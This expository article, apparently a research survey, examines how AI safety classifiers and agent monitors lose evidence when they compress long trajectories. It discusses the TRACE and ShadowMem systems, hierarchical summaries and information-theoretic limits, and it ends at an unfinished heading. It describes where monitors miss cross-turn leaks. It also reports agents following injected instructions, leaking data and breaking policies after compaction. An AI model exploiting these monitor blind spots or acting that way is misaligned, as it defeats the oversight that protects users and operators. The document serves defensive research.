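# Information loss when safety classifiers compress long contexts before judging

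## Why safety classifiers shorten long inputs

A safety classifier is a program, now usually a language model, that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and decides whether they are safe. Companies place classifiers between users and chatbots to stop harmful requests and replies. They also use them to watch agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. An agent may work on one task for hundreds of turns, and the record of that work can become too long for a classifier to read cheaply or reliably. Some systems therefore compress the record before the classifier reads it. Compression discards information, which may include the evidence the classifier's decision depends on.

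### What a judge reads and returns

The judge is the model that decides whether a text is safe. It can be a small classifier trained for the purpose or a large general model with suitable instructions. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of 15 openly available classifiers, treats the judge as a function that labels a text safe or unsafe. The judge reads the user's prompt when checking a request, and the prompt and reply joined together when checking a reply. Most of the classifiers in the study return only the label, and a few add a written rationale.

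The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example. The Qwen3Guard judge receives a task description, a safety policy, a list of harm categories (violence, self-harm, personal information and so on), the dialogue, and the required answer format. It returns a severity level and a category and, when it is checking a reply, whether the assistant refused the request. The severity levels are safe, controversial and unsafe, where "controversial" covers content whose harm depends on the setting. An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Other judges let the operator supply the policy. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* takes a written policy together with the content, so a gaming forum can screen for posts about cheating and a review site can screen for fake reviews.

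When the judge monitors an agent, its input is a trajectory, the full record of the run, which includes the user's requests, the agent's actions and replies, and the results its tools return. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides this record into turns. Each turn contains one action, the resulting observation from the environment and, sometimes, a further instruction from the user.

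### Missed cases and false alarms

A judge can miss unsafe inputs or flag safe ones, and a single score can easily obscure one of these errors. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the judge flags. Safe recall is the share of safe inputs that it passes, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus safe recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls.

Qwen3Guard's two modes show how reducing one type of error increases the other. The first two columns below come from Chen and colleagues, who tested the 8-billion-parameter version on 256-word texts. The other two columns are calculated from those results.

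| Mode | Unsafe recall | Safe recall | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 87.86% | 84.75% | 15.25% | 86.3% |
| Loose | 56.50% | 96.38% | 3.62% | 76.4% |

If 1,000 such texts arrive and only 10 are unsafe, strict mode catches about 9 of the 10 and raises about 151 false alarms, while loose mode catches about 6 and raises about 36. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 85% for strict mode and 96% for loose mode. A judge that passed every text would score 99% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss.

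In the same study, Google's ShieldGemma-9B classifier passed every 32,768-word text, safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues attribute failures of this kind mainly to dilution, the fall in detection as unsafe text becomes a smaller share of the input.

### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to 75 words, so a turn of 1,000 tokens is about 750 words. Providers generally charge by the token, with different rates for input and output.

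A model's context window is the amount of text it can work with at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for its current models, and the service rejects longer inputs. Dedicated classifiers can have far smaller windows. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a model that looks for attempts to override an AI system's instructions and has a window of 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. For longer prompts, Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

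An input that fits in the context window may still be hard to judge. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Safety classifiers are also tested mostly on short material. Chen and colleagues drew their samples from 17 public test sets, whose average prompt lengths range from 8 to 182 words. A good score on such sets is weak evidence of how well a classifier will judge a trajectory of 100,000 words.

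### What rereading costs

Judging long inputs would take a lot of compute even if the judge read them perfectly. To stop a harmful action, the judge must rule on each action before the agent carries it out, which means one judgment per turn. Wang and colleagues point out that if the judge rereads the whole history every time, the total work grows with the square of the number of turns.

The sum is easy to do. Let every turn add 1,000 tokens. The judge reads 1,000 tokens at turn 1, then 2,000 at turn 2, and 100,000 at turn 100. The total is

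1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050,000 tokens.

At each turn, a judge that keeps a running note reads only the 1,000 new tokens and a 500-token note on everything before them, then updates the note. Over 100 turns it reads 100 × 1,500 = 150,000 tokens, about one thirty-fourth as many as a judge that rereads the whole transcript each turn. The note size is realistic, since *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 512 tokens when it ran a note-keeping system as a comparison. Because the note stays the same size, the total reading grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the gap widens as the run goes on.

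| Turns | Full history at the end | Read when rereading everything | Read when keeping a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 tokens | 55,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 tokens | 5,050,000 | 150,000 |
| 180 | 180,000 tokens | 16,290,000 | 270,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 tokens | 500,500,000 | 1,500,000 |

These figures slightly understate the note-keeper's token use because they leave out the writing. If it rewrites the full note at every turn, it produces another 50,000 tokens over 100 turns, and if a separate model then reads the note to reach the verdict, that adds 50,000 more. The total of 250,000 is still about a twentieth of the tokens that rereading uses. Caching narrows the gap in price, since providers can charge less for input that the model has already processed. However, Anthropic notes that cached tokens take up as much room in the context window as any others.

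The calculation also depends on when the verdict is due. An auditor who examines a finished run needs to read its 100,000 tokens only once, which is less than the note-keeper uses. Token use grows quadratically when a live monitor rereads the whole transcript after each turn, as it may do because a verdict after the last turn comes too late to prevent anything. A live monitor could instead read only the newest turn each time, again for 100,000 tokens in total, but Wang and colleagues reject this option because such a judge cannot detect harm that builds up across turns.

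### Three ways to arrange the judge

Here, x is the original input, C is the compressor (the component that shortens it), and C(x) is the compressed version. Designs differ in what the judge receives. C(x) may be readable text, such as a summary or a running note, or it may be latent vectors, which are lists of numbers inside a model that carry information but aren't readable.

```
Summarise-then-judge: judge(C(x))
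    original input → compressor → compressed version → judge → verdict

Raw-only judge: judge(x)
    original input → judge → verdict

Dual-input judge: judge(x, C(x))
    original input → compressor → compressed version ─┐
    original input ───────────────────────────────────┴→ judge → verdict
```

Summarise-then-judge classifiers are cheaper to run than classifiers that judge the raw input. In ShadowMem, a system of this kind built by Wang and colleagues, the judge rules on each pending action from a running note. It cannot see anything the compressor left out. A judge that reads only the raw input has every detail, but it uses more tokens and may lose accuracy on long inputs.

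A dual-input judge reads both the full input x and its compressed version C(x), even though C(x) adds no fact that x lacks. TRACE, the main system of this type, attaches a set of latent vectors to the full trajectory. Hong and colleagues give two reasons for using both. Compression drops fine detail, so a judge that saw only the compressed version could miss decisive local evidence. But the compressed version may help the judge give weight to the risky passages of a long record. They therefore treat the raw trajectory as the primary input and the compressed version as a reference.

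A dual-input judge is worth using only if its verdicts are better, because it takes more time and memory than an ordinary judge. It still reads the full input, and the compressor has to run as well. In tests on a single graphics processor, Hong and colleagues measured 183 milliseconds per input for TRACE, against 155 for an ordinary judge fine-tuned on the same task. Peak memory was 31.9 gigabytes for TRACE and 15.4 for the ordinary judge.

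### How evidence spreads through a trajectory

How much any of these designs could lose depends on where the signs of danger appear in the input. Hong and colleagues distinguish three patterns and give each a working definition for one of their experiments.

Evidence is sparse when a few passages contain all the signs of harm and the rest of the input is harmless. One paper's definition allows at most three decisive passages in a longer benign context. The paper's examples include a long stretch of ordinary medical guidance in which a few late passages reveal that the user wants to fake a fever.

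Delayed evidence is an early cue whose meaning becomes clear only through a consequence at least four turns later. For example, a permission granted early in a run may look routine until the agent uses it for something else.

Compositional evidence consists of two or more passages that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Another case combines exaggerated claims about a product's effects, misleading advertising and a plan to reach consumers.

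This invented example includes all three. An agent is doing office work for a company. At turn 12, it reads a customer's file, as its task requires. At turn 90, it opens a web page and finds an email address that doesn't belong to anyone at the company. At turn 180, it emails the customer's file to that address, though nobody asked it to. The email command contains only the address and a neutral file name.

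Each of these turns gives a judge very little evidence on its own. At turn 12, the agent reads customer files, which is part of its job. At turn 90, it sees an address, as it would on thousands of web pages. Turn 180 is the harmful act, but the command doesn't show that the attachment holds the customer data from turn 12 or that the address came from the outside page at turn 90.

Suppose that in a second, harmless run, the user had asked at turn 1 for the file to go to that same address, which belongs to the customer's own accountant. The command at turn 180 could then be identical to the one in the first run. A judge that sees only turn 180 must give both runs the same verdict, so it either misses the leak or blocks a legitimate email. Getting better at reading single turns doesn't solve this, and neither does scanning the trajectory in separate segments, unless one segment contains all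 the turns that matter.

The example is sparse because only 3 of its 180 turns matter, or 3,000 of 180,000 tokens at the rate used above. It is delayed because 168 turns separate reading the file from sending the email. It is also compositional because the offence is the combination of a private source and an unauthorised destination. Hong and colleagues excluded such mixed cases from their experiment on the three patterns so that each group would test one difficulty. This makes the comparison cleaner, but real leaks may combine the patterns.

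Similar leaks occur in the test data. Hong and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to read an email that contains an instruction to look up the user's future flight and send a summary to a third person. The agent follows the instruction, and both TRACE and the fine-tuned judge classified the run as safe. In another case, an agent searches a clinic's records for patients with Huntington's disease and emails the list out, and TRACE classified that run as safe too. Each case has only two or three decisive steps, close together, so length cannot fully explain the errors. A judge may receive every relevant turn and still fail to connect the data's source with its destination.

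## The information a judge loses with a compressed input

Suppose a judge passes the run in which the agent emails out a customer's file. Either its input lacked the link between the file, the outside web page and the email, or the judge failed to use that link. Compression can remove the link, but it may also make a surviving link easier to notice. Information theory, the branch of probability that measures how much one variable reveals about another, distinguishes these two effects.

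### Processing cannot add information

Let y be the label, safe or unsafe. Entropy, written H(y), measures an observer's uncertainty about y before reading anything. If half of all runs are unsafe, H(y) is one bit. After reading the input x, the observer has a remaining uncertainty H(y | x). Mutual information is the reduction:

I(y; x) = H(y) − H(y | x)

The data processing inequality limits what anyone can compute from x. No function of x can carry more information about the label than x does:

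I(y; C(x)) ≤ I(y; x)

Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves this with the chain rule, which adds up the information gained by learning two things in turn. Applied to the pair of x and C(x), in either order, the rule gives

I(y; x, C(x)) = I(y; x) + I(y; C(x) | x)

I(y; x, C(x)) = I(y; C(x)) + I(y; x | C(x))

Someone who already has x learns nothing more about y from C(x), so the last term of the upper line is zero. Therefore, I(y; x) = I(y; C(x)) + I(y; x | C(x)). The second term on the right is the information about the label that compression loses, and it cannot be negative.

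The inequality covers summaries that a language model writes from x alone, even if the model words its summary differently each time. Whatever the model learned in training counts as part of the function C, since it is the same for every input. The inequality would not apply to a compressor that looked up the recipient in a company directory, because the lookup would add a fact that x lacks.

### The detection ceiling

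Total variation distance (TV) turns this limit into a limit on balanced accuracy. Let P1(x) be the share of unsafe runs that produce the input x, and P0(x) the share of safe runs that do. Han (2021), in *f-divergence, joint range, and statistical decision theory*, defines the distance as half the summed differences:

TV(P0, P1) = ½ Σ |P0(x) − P1(x)|

It is 0 when each input is equally likely to come from a safe run as from an unsafe one, and 1 when no input can come from both. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 assign to the same set of inputs. The next step uses this form.

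Let A be the set of inputs that a judge passes. Its safe recall is P0(A) and its unsafe recall is 1 − P1(A), so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P0(A) + 1 − P1(A)] = ½ + ½ [P0(A) − P1(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P0, P1)

The right-hand side is the detection ceiling. A judge reaches it by flagging every input that is more common among unsafe runs than among safe ones. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses this classical bound to measure how far language-model judges fall short of what their input allows.

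Compression can lower the best score a judge can achieve or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If a judge scores 84% from summaries, a judge with the raw inputs could write the same summaries, apply the same rule and also score 84%. The argument holds however an operator weighs misses against false alarms.

Invented figures for the customer-file leak can illustrate the effect, assuming that the only sign of danger is the link between the private file, the outside page and the email. The link is visible in 98% of unsafe raw inputs and 2% of safe ones, where the customer may have approved the transfer by telephone. In summaries, it is visible for 70% of unsafe runs and 2% of safe ones.

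| Judge's input | Link visible, unsafe runs | Link visible, safe runs | TV | Detection ceiling | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 98% | 0.86 bits |
| Summary | 70% | 2% | 0.68 | 84% | 0.43 bits |

Because the only possible observations are link and no link, TV is the difference between the two percentages. The last column assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, so a perfect input would carry one bit. Summarising lowers the ceiling by 14 points and removes half the information.

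### When a summary loses nothing

A compressed version loses no information about the label when it is sufficient, which means that

p(y | C(x)) = p(y | x)

for every input that can occur. In practice, the compressor may give two inputs the same summary only if they are equally likely to be unsafe. "The agent emailed the customer's file to an outside address" fails this condition. It fits both the leak and the harmless run in which the file went to the customer's accountant.

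A sufficient summary can be very short, such as a single bit recording whether the link is visible in the example above. But a compressor that can work out that bit has already made the judgment, so the hard part is deciding what to keep. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) calculated the best possible trade-off between prompt length and error on synthetic prompts in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*. Existing compressors fell far short of it, and having the question in advance made a large difference. A safety compressor has the question in general terms, but at turn 12 it cannot predict that a routine file read will matter at turn 180.

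Hong and colleagues express sufficiency in terms of hidden risk factors, Z, which might include an outsider's control over the agent. They assume that the label, y, depends on the trajectory only through Z. Their Proposition 1 states that if TRACE's latent vectors, S, give the same distribution over Z as the full trajectory does, they also give the same probability that the run is unsafe. This is because both probabilities are averages of p(y | Z) over that distribution.

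Proposition 2 bounds the error when the beliefs differ:

|p(unsafe | x) − p(unsafe | S)| ≤ TV(p(Z | x), p(Z | S))

Here TV compares two beliefs about Z, one formed from the trajectory and one from S. Suppose the trajectory supports a 90% probability that an outsider controls the agent, and S supports 60%. The two estimates of the probability that the run is unsafe can differ by at most 30 points. The verdict changes only if these estimates fall on opposite sides of the judge's threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a drop in the estimate from 90% to 60% leaves the verdict unchanged, while a drop from 55% to 45% turns a flag into a pass.

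Both propositions are idealisations. Hong and colleagues say the condition in Proposition 1 is unlikely to hold exactly, and they did not estimate the mismatch in Proposition 2, so the bound does not quantify TRACE's error. The bound also applies to a judge that reads only S, whereas TRACE's judge also has the full trajectory.

The information bottleneck objective describes the best compromise when a compressor cannot keep everything:

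maximise I(S; y) − β · I(S; x)

The first term rewards information about the label. The second penalises information about the input as a whole, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty. A compressor that followed this objective would drop the agent's routine office work and keep the link. Hong and colleagues use the bottleneck to explain, after the fact, why a moderate number of latent vectors worked best, but they trained TRACE on ordinary classification error and measured neither term.

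He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, came closer to measuring this loss. They estimated the mutual information between documents and model-written summaries of them, for question answering, and found that larger compressors preserved more. But their estimate covers information about the document, not about a safety label, and a summary could preserve most of what happened in 180 turns and still omit the link. The number of documents compared also limits how high the estimate can go, and the largest compressors in two model families reached that limit on a set of patient records.

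In the same study, the summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of the compressors' errors, contained no answer in 33.3%, and left out necessary details in 30.4%. A summary can therefore give a judge false information as well as omit information it needs.

Nobody appears to have measured the mutual information I(y; C(x)), or the total variation distance between safe and unsafe inputs, for real agent trajectories. Chodrow notes that computing mutual information requires good estimates of the joint distribution, which are usually unavailable. Such estimates are far from feasible for texts of 100,000 words.

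### Why the lower ceiling can still win

A ceiling is the accuracy of the best possible judge, and real judges fall below it. Suppose a raw-only judge detects the link in 55% of unsafe inputs and raises false alarms on 2% of safe ones. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (55 + 98) = 76.5%, lower than the 84% of a perfect reader of summaries. If it detects the link in 90% of unsafe inputs, its balanced accuracy is 94%, higher than that of the summary reader. The two designs are equally accurate when the raw-only judge detects the link in 70% of unsafe inputs.

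Something similar happens in question answering. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 4 percentage points higher on questions about patient records when it read summaries written by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than when it read the full records. On questions about company filings, it kept 97% of its full-text accuracy when it read summaries. The summarising models were given the question in both tests, which favours summaries.

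Xu divides a judge's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. The division uses a second distance, TV_H, which is the largest gap P0(A) − P1(A) that judges with a given stock of background knowledge can achieve. Writing BA for balanced accuracy,

1 − BA = (½ − ½ · TV) + ½ · (TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½ · TV_H − BA)

The terms are, in order, the irreducible, knowledge and utilisation parts. The irreducible part comes from evidence missing from the input. The knowledge part comes from evidence that is present but that the judge lacks the background to recognise, such as an internal code for a confidential project. The utilisation part comes from evidence that the judge could have recognised but did not use.

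If every judge in the running example knows what the link means, the knowledge part of the shortfall is zero, and the rest divides as shown in the table below. The last row adds a more realistic summary judge, which catches nine-tenths of the links that remain in the summaries.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Irreducible part | Utilisation part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-only, notices 55% | 76.5% | 2 points | 21.5 points |
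| Raw-only, notices 90% | 94% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Perfect reader of summaries | 84% | 16 points | 0 points |
| Summary judge, catches 63% | 80.5% | 16 points | 3.5 points |

A better judge or better instructions can reduce the utilisation part of the loss, but recovering the 14 points of irreducible loss that summarising added requires a better summary or the original input.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The reasoning must contain information about the model's output to help a monitor, but containing it does not guarantee that it will help. They trace a practical monitor's error to two sources: failure to predict from the reasoning what the model will do, and failure to recognise misbehaviour in the result. They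 expect the second to dominate with current models. Both failures keep a monitor below the ceiling, so a change of input format might help.

### Giving the judge both inputs

A dual-input judge has the same ceiling as a raw-only judge because C(x) adds no information about the label once x is known. This is the zero term in the upper line of the chain rule. In the running example, the ceiling stays at 98%. If the dual-input judge does better than the raw-only judge, it must be making better use of x.

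Standard information theory cannot express how processing an input makes its information more usable, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) replace that observer with a restricted family of predictors and define usable information as how much an input improves the best prediction the family can make. In their clearest example, an encrypted message and its decrypted text carry the same information in the standard sense, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted text, so decryption increases the usable information without adding any facts.

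*Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same reasoning to features computed from a dataset, which can make existing information easier to use without adding any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also treats information as dependent on the observer's computing resources. A compressed reference could help in this way a judge that struggles to connect turns 12, 90 and 180 by itself. The theory shows only that such a gain is possible, and the compressor still has to find the link between those turns.

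The possible gain depends on how often the compressor omits the same links that the judge misses. Suppose the raw-only judge, which notices 55% of the links, also receives the summaries, which show 70%. Suppose also that it reads the summaries perfectly, flags a run whenever it sees the link in either the raw context or the summary, and keeps its false alarms at 2%.

| Overlap between the two | Unsafe recall | Balanced accuracy |
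|---|---|---|
| The judge notices only links that the summary also shows | 70% | 84% |
| The judge's oversights are independent of the summary's omissions | about 86% | about 92% |
| The judge notices every link that the summary omits | 98% | 98% |

A judge that didn't use the summaries would stay at 76.5%. A strong judge can do worse if it relies on them too much. The one that detects 90% of the links would fall from 94% to 84% if it used only the summaries.

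### Tests with a known ceiling

To test how well language models use evidence, Xu built data with an exactly known ceiling. In each case, a user of a system shared by several customers asks for a personal detail, the assistant states a value, and the judge must decide whether that value leaked from another customer's data. There were 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values. Xu drew two values at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the user, so a leaked value looked exactly like a correct one and TV was 0. Xu raised TV by giving some of the leaks a value of the wrong kind, such as the blood group O+ for a delivery address. TV equals the share of leaks changed this way.

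At TV = 0, nine language models scored at chance, the best possible result. At TV = 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right field scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added one instruction telling the judge to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without it, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At TV = 0, where no improvement was possible, the average stayed near chance (50.3% before, 49.2% after).

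The models improved by 25 points with no new evidence about the case, which is encouraging for dual-input judges. They ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and stronger models now exist, so the size of the gain may be out of date.

In another control, designed to isolate the role of knowledge, Xu chose the leaked value in advance from the field's own set of four. The ceiling was again 100%, but the models scored 49.8% because knowledge of addresses or dates could not identify the chosen value.

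A further experiment tested the effect of having a reference separately from the effect of being told how to use it. Some judges received a real second run of the same request, made after Xu had changed the other customer's data. Others received the user's true value from storage. Without either reference, a judge had to imagine the second run. Half of the conditions added a rule to compare the two values and block the response if they differed.

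| Reference given to the judge | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (imagined when the rule applied) | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| User's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Without the rule, the models scored only about a third of the way from chance to perfect with either reference. One model had the true value and still scored 49%. The bottom row covers six models, so small differences between rows mean little. The imagined run could not have helped, because the model computed it from the record it already had. It matched the real second run in 1.2% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing, mostly because the models repeated the value they had just seen.

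These results apply to compressed references only by analogy. Xu studied properties defined across two runs, such as whether a response would have changed if another customer's data had been different. A judge can't determine that from a single record, but it can often tell from a full trajectory whether an agent leaked a file. Xu's references also added new facts, which raised the best performance a judge could reach. C(x) can't do this. The need for a procedure may still carry over, because a judge can have a useful reference and fail to use it. TRACE gives its judge no written comparison rule, so the judge has to learn the equivalent in training.

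A rule can also focus a model too narrowly. When Xu told models to compare only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean responses. A similar choice arises when a summariser is given a fixed list of things to record. A rule that works for one property also does not always work for another. In a test for sycophancy, where an assistant's verdict follows the user's stated opinion, GPT-4o's score fell from 99% to 89% when it was given the comparison rule.

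A claim that a judge lacks necessary information can be wrong, as an earlier version of the benchmark shows. Xu wrote its pairs of values by hand, and two leading language models certified all 40 kinds of detail as impossible to judge from one record. A statistical check then found that the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranked one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a cue that models had been using. After Xu removed it, the score for judges with the true value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%.

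Xu placed the stated value in the middle of synthetic agent trajectories and varied their length from 2 to 64 turns. Judges with a single record scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length because the evidence was absent. Judges with a real second run and the rule averaged 86.3% at 16 turns. As the trajectories grew, five of the seven models held steady or improved by up to 9 points, but Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns, a drop that their scores on short trajectories had not predicted. Both models had the decisive evidence and the rule at every length, so they lost accuracy because they failed to use them.

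## Judging from written summaries and running notes

A judge that misses evidence in a long record may find it in a compressed version, if the compressor kept it. Two methods produce compressed versions that people can read. Hierarchical summarisation splits the record into segments, summarises each one, merges the summaries and gives the result to the judge. In the other method, a model keeps a running note and rewrites it at every turn.

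### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Ordinary safety classifiers score one interaction at a time, and some abuse doesn't show at that scale. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), describe how Anthropic looks for such patterns:

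1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and its reply. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary has a few hundred tokens and covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down what the user does, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
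3. The instructions for summarising also define tiers of harm, with examples, so the model assigns a tier as it writes. The tier determines which accounts go to human review.
4. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it points to a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Step 4 lets a person check an alarm against the originals and dismiss it, so this is not a pure summarise-then-judge design. Omissions do more damage here than false accusations because an account whose usage summary looks harmless gets no such check, although Anthropic's ordinary classifiers still run alongside the summaries.

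The published evidence on omissions is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and found 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for a decision about harm. But they graded each summary against its own interaction, so a summary could count as complete while omitting a detail that matters only in combination with another interaction. For the usage summaries, Sumers and colleagues compared the harm tiers with reviewers' conclusions but published no figures. Those reviewers had started from the same summaries, so their conclusions could easily miss a harm that a summary left out.

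The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the written specification of harms did not cover. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### A note rewritten at every turn

ShadowMem, which Wang and colleagues called MAGE in the first version of their paper, has two components. The memory manager, M, maintains the note, and the judge, J, rules on the agent's next action:

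m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

verdict_t = J(a_t | m_t)

Here m_t is the note at turn t, s_{t−1} is the turn just finished, and a_t is the action the agent now proposes. At each turn, the manager overwrites the old note. The judge then reads the new note and the proposed action, and returns "approve" or "reject" with a reason. Approval lets the action run, while rejection stops the agent and sends the reason to a human operator. The manager and the judge are the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with different instructions.

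The judge therefore reads only the pending action in its original form. When the agent in the running example proposes its email at turn 180, the judge reads the recipient's address and the neutral file name directly, but it relies on the note for all the context needed to interpret them.

The manager also reads the pending action and is instructed to analyze it, a detail that appears in the system's prompts but not in the equation. It must record the user's intent, the relevant context and any match with known attack patterns, such as sending confidential data to outsiders under a harmless pretext. The note therefore combines a summary of the past with a first opinion on the action.

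In one of the worked examples, a user asks an agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact at another company and email the document to that contact. The compressor's note at the second step records that the document is marked confidential and contains unpublished financial projections. By the third step the compressor has added a recommendation to block the email immediately, which in effect decides the case before the judge reads the note. The judge, which had approved the search and the lookup, then rejects the email.

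Wang and colleagues train both components by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. For each input they sample eight outputs and favour those that score above the group's average. The judge earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The note's reward depends on the current verdict and on those that follow:

R(m_t) = Σ γ^(k−t) · [verdict k is correct], summed over turns k = t to the end

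The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly later verdicts lose weight. Without the terms for later verdicts, a manager could learn to drop anything that doesn't help with the current action. A separate penalty discourages long notes. For notes over 2,500 characters (about 400 words), the penalty is λ times the note's length in characters divided by 5,000. With the usual setting of λ = 1, the penalty for a 3,000-character note is 0.6.

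Later verdicts add little to the reward for an early note. In their tests with hostile users, Wang and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.25, so a correct verdict three turns later adds only 1/64 as much as a correct verdict now. A correct verdict at turn 180 would add less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the reward for the note at turn 13, which first covers the customer's file. A γ of 0.99 would raise that to 0.19, but this setting made the system worse in the experiments, which they attribute to noise from so many distant verdicts. For their tests with hostile web pages and messages, they used γ = 0, which gives no credit for later verdicts. The reward therefore gives the manager almost no direct reason to keep an early cue until turn 180, though it may still do so if it has learned a general habit of recording sensitive files.

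### Where the link gets lost

If a hierarchical summariser divides the 180 turns of the running example into 18 segments of 10, the decisive turns fall into three of those segments.

| Turns | In the original | An invented but fair summary |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | The agent opens a named customer's file | Looked up customer records for an account review |
| 81–90 | A web page shows an outside email address | Researched suppliers online |
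| 171–180 | The agent emails the file to that address | Sent follow-up correspondence with an attachment |

All three summaries are true, but merging them with 15 others produces a report of routine office work, and the judge passes the run. Paraphrasing has removed the customer's name and the address, the only details that could link one segment to another. The model that summarised turns 171 to 180 didn't have turn 90 in its input, so it couldn't have noted where the address came from. The merging model receives all 18 summaries, but it could have made the connection only if the exact address had appeared in two of them.

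A running note avoids the cuts between segments, because the manager always has the previous note. But the manager must decide whether to record the file at turn 13 and the address at turn 91, long before the email. If it records the file, that line must then remain in the note through 167 rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping the line, the chance that it is still there at turn 180 is 0.99^167, or about 19%. To raise that to 90%, the chance of losing the line in each rewrite could be only about 1 in 1,600.

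That calculation assumes every rewrite is equally likely to lose information, which may be too pessimistic. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied agents that replace their own history with a summary when it grows too long, which is called compaction. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, so a rule that gets into the first summary seems fairly likely to survive any given later rewrite. The address at turn 90, however, would probably never get into a summary.

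ShadowMem might still catch the leak in another way. Its manager has instructions to record what the user wants, and nobody asked for this email. A judge with a complete list of the user's requests could reject the email because the user never requested it, even without knowing where the address came from. But in the harmless version of the run, the user asked at turn 1 for the file to go to the customer's accountant. If that request is missing from the note by turn 180, the judge cannot tell whether the user never made it or the manager omitted it. The judge will block a legitimate email because it cannot go back to turn 1 to check.

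Agents can break a policy when compaction drops it from their own memory. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that agents never broke a policy they could see in full, but a single compaction raised the violation rate to 30% across models and to 59% for the worst affected. In a test with one model, the violation rate was 60% when the summary lacked the policy and zero when the researchers added it back to the same summary by hand. An uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens also led to no violations, so context length was not the cause.

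Compaction raised violations of an organisation's own policies by 50 percentage points but violations of general safety norms by only 6, because models have learned those norms in training. A judge probably has a similar weakness. It can recognise a request for explosives without a note, but it cannot know from training that a particular accountant is allowed to receive a particular file.

When a summary drops a rule, repeating the rule afterwards does not always restore compliance. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that tidies an inbox and must ask before deleting anything. It made no unauthorised deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of 100 afterwards, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the rule. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions. A safety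 judge that reads only a summary is vulnerable to the same loss, though these rates don't transfer to it because the agents were carrying out tasks, not judging them.

ShadowMem's notes can also introduce errors. In the strategy document example, the user describes the recipient as a chief technology officer at a company called CloudMatrix and mentions possible partnerships. CloudMatrix is not among the document's named competitors printed in the trace. The final note nevertheless calls the recipient an officer "at a potential competitor", then a few lines later "at a competitor", and the judge repeats the stronger version as a reason for rejecting the email. The verdict matched the correct label, but nothing in the printed trace supports that part of the judge's reasoning.

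Another printed trace contains an error closer to the running example. An agent reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions, and more planted text appears in an inbox and a fake error message. By the last step, the note wrongly lists the user as the source of the false claims. The judge still approves the right action, because the user had asked the agent to read the page. In the running example, whether there is an offence depends on whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's web page, so a note that confuses the two could reverse the verdict.

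### What summaries gain

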